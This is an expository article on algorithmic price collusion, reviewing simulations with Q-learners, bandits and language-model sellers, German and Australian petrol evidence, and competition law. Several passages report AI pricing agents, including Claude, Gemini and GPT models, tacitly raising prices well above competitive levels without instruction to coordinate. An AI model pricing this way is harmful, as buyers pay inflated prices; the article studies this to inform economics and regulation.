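Some critics conclude that high prices in simulations mostly result from too little exploration, a view that *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) attributes to Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023). The bandit results partly support this view, since enough exploration lowers prices for several kinds of learner. But each random price is likely to earn less than the best price the seller knows. Firms therefore have a good reason to explore less over time, and high prices can survive when they do.

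The criticism applies better to sellers that ignore their rivals than to Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners, many of which had learned exact best responses to each other. Wu and Zeevi show that a seller that ignores its rivals does better by varying its price more than they do, which pushes all of them toward exploring enough to make prices competitive. A seller that includes rivals' prices in its demand estimates also earns more than one that doesn't. A firm that could compare these programs would therefore have little reason to keep the one that sometimes reaches high prices by accident.

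### Learning about prices the seller did not charge

In 2022, the economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes tested Q-learners that update their estimates for all prices at once. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, explains that these learners used estimates of what each price would have earned in a given period. They learned much faster than ordinary Q-learners, and their prices typically fell to the competitive level. We would expect this if high prices depend on out-of-date estimates, as they do in spontaneous coupling.

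Bichler and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared seven algorithms. Three of the seven used the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned. When both sellers used algorithms of this kind, they reached competitive prices within 10,000 periods. When neither did, the median time was 600,000 periods, and some pairs took several million. But a seller can make this calculation only if it sees its rival's price and knows how demand responds to prices, and many real sellers don't know how demand responds.

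### Changing prices at different times

In most simulations, all sellers update their prices at the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues instead gave each of two Q-learners its own random clock. Whenever one updated its price, the other also updated with probability q. At q = 1 they always updated together, and at q = 0 they almost never did.

For Q-learners without memory, high prices depended on the sellers updating simultaneously. At low values of q, the profit gain was close to what the coarse list of prices would produce alone. In a version with two prices, the sellers cycled between cooperation and defection for 100,000 simultaneous updates. When Conjeaud and colleagues then separated the updates, cooperation collapsed, because a seller that returned to the high price met a rival still charging the low one and learned that the high price earned less.

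Sellers that could see each other's current price still earned high profits and punished price cuts, even at q = 0. When they saw only the rival's average price since their own last update, high profits and punishment nearly disappeared at low values of q. So separate timing mainly disrupts collusion between sellers that can't see their rival's current price.

The result doesn't extend to every simple program. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that sellers who estimate demand while ignoring their rivals, then charge the price that looks best, can reach high prices without punishment or exact synchronisation.

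### Different rivals and additional sellers

If high prices depend on sellers making matching moves, they should be harder to reach when sellers use different algorithms. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using sellers run by language models, the technology behind chatbots. They used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, with written instructions that told "patient" sellers to consider future profits and impatient ones to consider only present profits.

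| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with less access to price data | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller (both patient) | 21% |
| One patient model, one Q-learner still learning | 8% |
| One patient model, one Q-learner no longer learning | 2% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
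| Five patient language models | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model led and the smaller one followed, although the pair took longer to settle than models of equal size. A clear division of roles can apparently keep prices high even when the sellers differ.

The effect of adding sellers is less regular. Three language models charged higher prices than two did, while five barely exceeded the competitive price. The percentages aren't perfectly comparable, because adding sellers usually lowers the competitive price. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the monopoly price is 31 percent above the competitive price with two sellers and 54 percent above it with four.

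Frick found that profit gains fell less as sellers were added when the learners used neural networks, averaging about 30 percent for two sellers and 25 percent for three. Four sellers gained less and learned more slowly. Profit gains had also declined gradually for Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners, probably because sellers that can react to each other's prices don't depend on chance matches alone.

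### How long learning takes

Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed hundreds of thousands of periods, and den Boer and colleagues objected that profits that far in the future are worth almost nothing to a firm. Frick replies with a faster algorithm, soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks to apply what it learns from one price to similar prices and learns where to explore. In the same two-seller market, it could reach high prices with punishment in about 50,000 periods instead of about a million. With hourly price changes, that is a little under six years instead of more than a century.

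The faster learning was less reliable. Over 100 runs, the average profit gain was about 30 percent, compared with 85 percent for Calvano and colleagues' main Q-learners and about 40 percent for sellers that choose prices at random. Frick also forced sellers to undercut their rival for one period at the end of the runs, and found this unprofitable in 36 percent of tests. The figure was 41 percent after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, so unprofitable undercutting isn't by itself a sign of high prices. The rival's response is stronger evidence. In the end-of-run tests where undercutting was unprofitable, the rival typically cut its price in response, and both sellers then gradually returned to higher prices.

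Firms may even prefer slow algorithms. In *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026) let firms choose how fast their algorithms learn and counted all the profit, including what firms earned during learning. A firm that learned to cut its price very quickly would only make its rival cut sooner too. The firms therefore chose slow algorithms, even though prices were certain to become competitive eventually. Buyers in such a market can pay more than the competitive price for a long time, even if the sellers never settle on cooperation.

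Theorists know more about where Q-learners can stay than about how they get there. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) proved a convergence result for Q-learners that remember a limited number of past rounds. The result applies to any equilibrium of the repeated game in which a player who deviates, after any history, strictly loses by it. If the learners' estimates start close enough to those that support the equilibrium, and their learning steps are small enough and shrink over time, they will keep to its strategies with a probability that can be made as close to 1 as desired.

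For patient players, such equilibria can come close to almost any payoffs that the folk theorem allows, from those of permanent cooperation to much worse ones. The result shows that Q-learners can sustain high prices, but not how likely they are to reach those prices from a random start, which is the part of the problem where chance could matter most.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can reach high prices much faster than the learners above, partly because they already have knowledge from training. In 2024, Sara Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 run two competing firms for 300 periods. Each model's instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of coordination, but prices quickly rose above the competitive level.

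Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested whether this depends on the model. Four sellers competed for 200 periods in a larger version of Calvano and colleagues' market, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Each seller ran on its provider's cheapest model at the lowest reasoning setting. The sellers saw prices from the previous 20 periods and could leave themselves short notes, but couldn't communicate. Lee ran each market 20 times and measured the last 50 periods.

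| Sellers | Average profit gain | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers' figure is negative because they usually drifted far above the monopoly price and lost customers, not because they competed. Mixing models had no clear overall effect, with an average gain of 31 percent in mixed markets and 40 percent in uniform ones. The market with one of each model had the largest drop, but even that could be due to chance after allowing for the number of comparisons Lee made.

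In mixed markets, the models that kept prices up didn't earn the most. Gemini started and settled at the highest prices, while partners that charged a few cents less took more of the customers. By contrast, two learners who cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma earn the same.

### Reasoning compared with trial and error

A language model might keep its price high because it expects a price cut to start a price war, or because high prices have been profitable so far. Only the second case could be stochastic collusion. Bichler and colleagues came close to distinguishing the two cases by changing what information the models received and how they answered.

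In one arrangement, the model chose a price every period and saw the full history of both sellers' prices. In the other, it saw only summaries of its own results and chose a set of probabilities for different prices every 25 or 50 periods. When both sellers used the model and offered the same product, consumers kept 15 percent of the available gains from trade in the first arrangement and 95 percent in the second.

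The models' notes differed in a similar way. In the first arrangement, 94 percent of notes mentioned strategies such as avoiding a price war or holding a high price for the rival to follow. When models updated every 25 periods from summaries, the share was 34 percent, and they wrote mostly about which prices had sold well. Bichler and colleagues reproduced much of the second group's behaviour with a simple search rule that favours recently profitable prices and rarely tries higher ones. So when language models searched by trial and error, they mostly learned to compete.

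Bichler and colleagues also changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products. The information the model received about its rival affected prices much more than the form of its answer did. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price, or summarising the history, roughly halved the gap between the price and the competitive level.

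Fish and colleagues inserted concerns about price wars into a model's plans and reran the market from that point, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). The model then charged significantly more. This is more direct evidence than a model's notes, which may not show why it chose a price. The experiment suggests that reasoning about rivals can raise prices, though it doesn't prove that such reasoning explains every high price.

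Some of Lee's sellers behaved more like satisfied learners. After period 30, Gemini changed its price in 8 percent of periods and Claude in 3 percent, and each responded to a new undercut by lowering its price only about one time in five. Neither seems to have protected high prices with a reliable threat of retaliation. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly level, and their prices then fell and settled, so they did not reach high prices through a lucky run.

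Good profits don't fully explain why they stopped, either. In four runs, all the Gemini sellers stayed at 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, they called this a stable cooperative equilibrium. A Bush–Mosteller learner that aspired to at least the competitive profit would have been dissatisfied and tried something else.

A seller that learns by trial and error can still follow a rival that keeps its price high. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, a model that saw full price histories repeatedly returned to a high price. Its rival, which saw only its own results, gradually learned that it could sell at higher prices too, and earned 71 percent of the profit in the last 100 periods. This is a single run, and because only one seller was learning without seeing its rival's prices, it is closer to following a leader than to two learners finding cooperation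 by chance.

### Evidence from real markets

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that in local markets with two stations, margins rose after both adopted pricing algorithms, but not when only one did. According to Frick, margins rose by almost a third, and the increase took a couple of years to emerge. This pattern is consistent with algorithms gradually learning to coordinate, and is unlikely to result from one firm simply getting better at pricing.

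Assad and colleagues couldn't observe the petrol stations' pricing software, so they inferred when stations had adopted it from sudden changes in their pricing. Their evidence therefore doesn't show how the stations coordinated. Margins could rise when both stations use algorithms, whether those algorithms punish price cuts, learn from matching moves or only react quickly to each other. The slow rise in margins doesn't show which mechanism was responsible either, since human managers in an Australian petrol market took a similar time to learn to coordinate.

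Studies of online sellers face the same problem. Lee cites Leon Musolff's finding that price patterns on Amazon are consistent with tacit collusion, and Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay's finding that prices can rise for everyone when some sellers have faster pricing technology than others. Differences in speed can therefore lead to high prices without learned cooperation or matching algorithms.

Petrol price rules provide some indirect evidence about timing. Western Australia has required stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day, since 2001, and Conjeaud and colleagues report that most academic studies link the scheme to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany also made petrol prices easier to compare but did not require simultaneous changes, and competition increased. This contrast agrees with Conjeaud and colleagues' simulations, but the two markets differ in many other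 ways, and the Australian rule began long before modern learning algorithms were common.

There is hardly any field evidence on language models yet because, as Keppo and colleagues note, firms have begun using them to set prices too recently to generate much public data. To identify stochastic collusion in any market, researchers would need the algorithms' code and a record of their prices and profits from the beginning. They could then rerun the learning with different random choices and see whether high prices depended on an early run of matching moves.

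### Competition law

As of late 2026, competition law generally doesn't prohibit parallel high prices that nobody agreed on. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that the current legal theory of collusion focuses on explicit agreements, so sellers can lawfully arrive at the same prices in other ways. In the United States, Douglas and colleagues note, courts often look for extra evidence of coordination, such as communication or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone. Independent bandit learners would produce neither, since they don't communicate and each adjusts its prices only to raise its own profit. European Union law also requires an agreement or a concerted practice, and leaves firms free to adapt independently to what their rivals do. An agreement to make algorithms coordinate would still fall under competition law, even if the algorithms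 then set every price.

Recent cases and statutes have dealt mainly with shared pricing software. The US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which makes software that recommends rents to landlords, targeted the sharing of information between competitors. California's law on "common pricing algorithms", in force since January 2026, covers tools that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data. A New York law restricts software that coordinates rents between landlords. Sharing software isn't always enough for liability. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same pricing program. Two sellers that each train their own algorithm on their own sales therefore seem to fall outside these rules. Two sellers that buy identical copies of UCB probably do too, because the copies can reach high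 prices without using any data about competitors.
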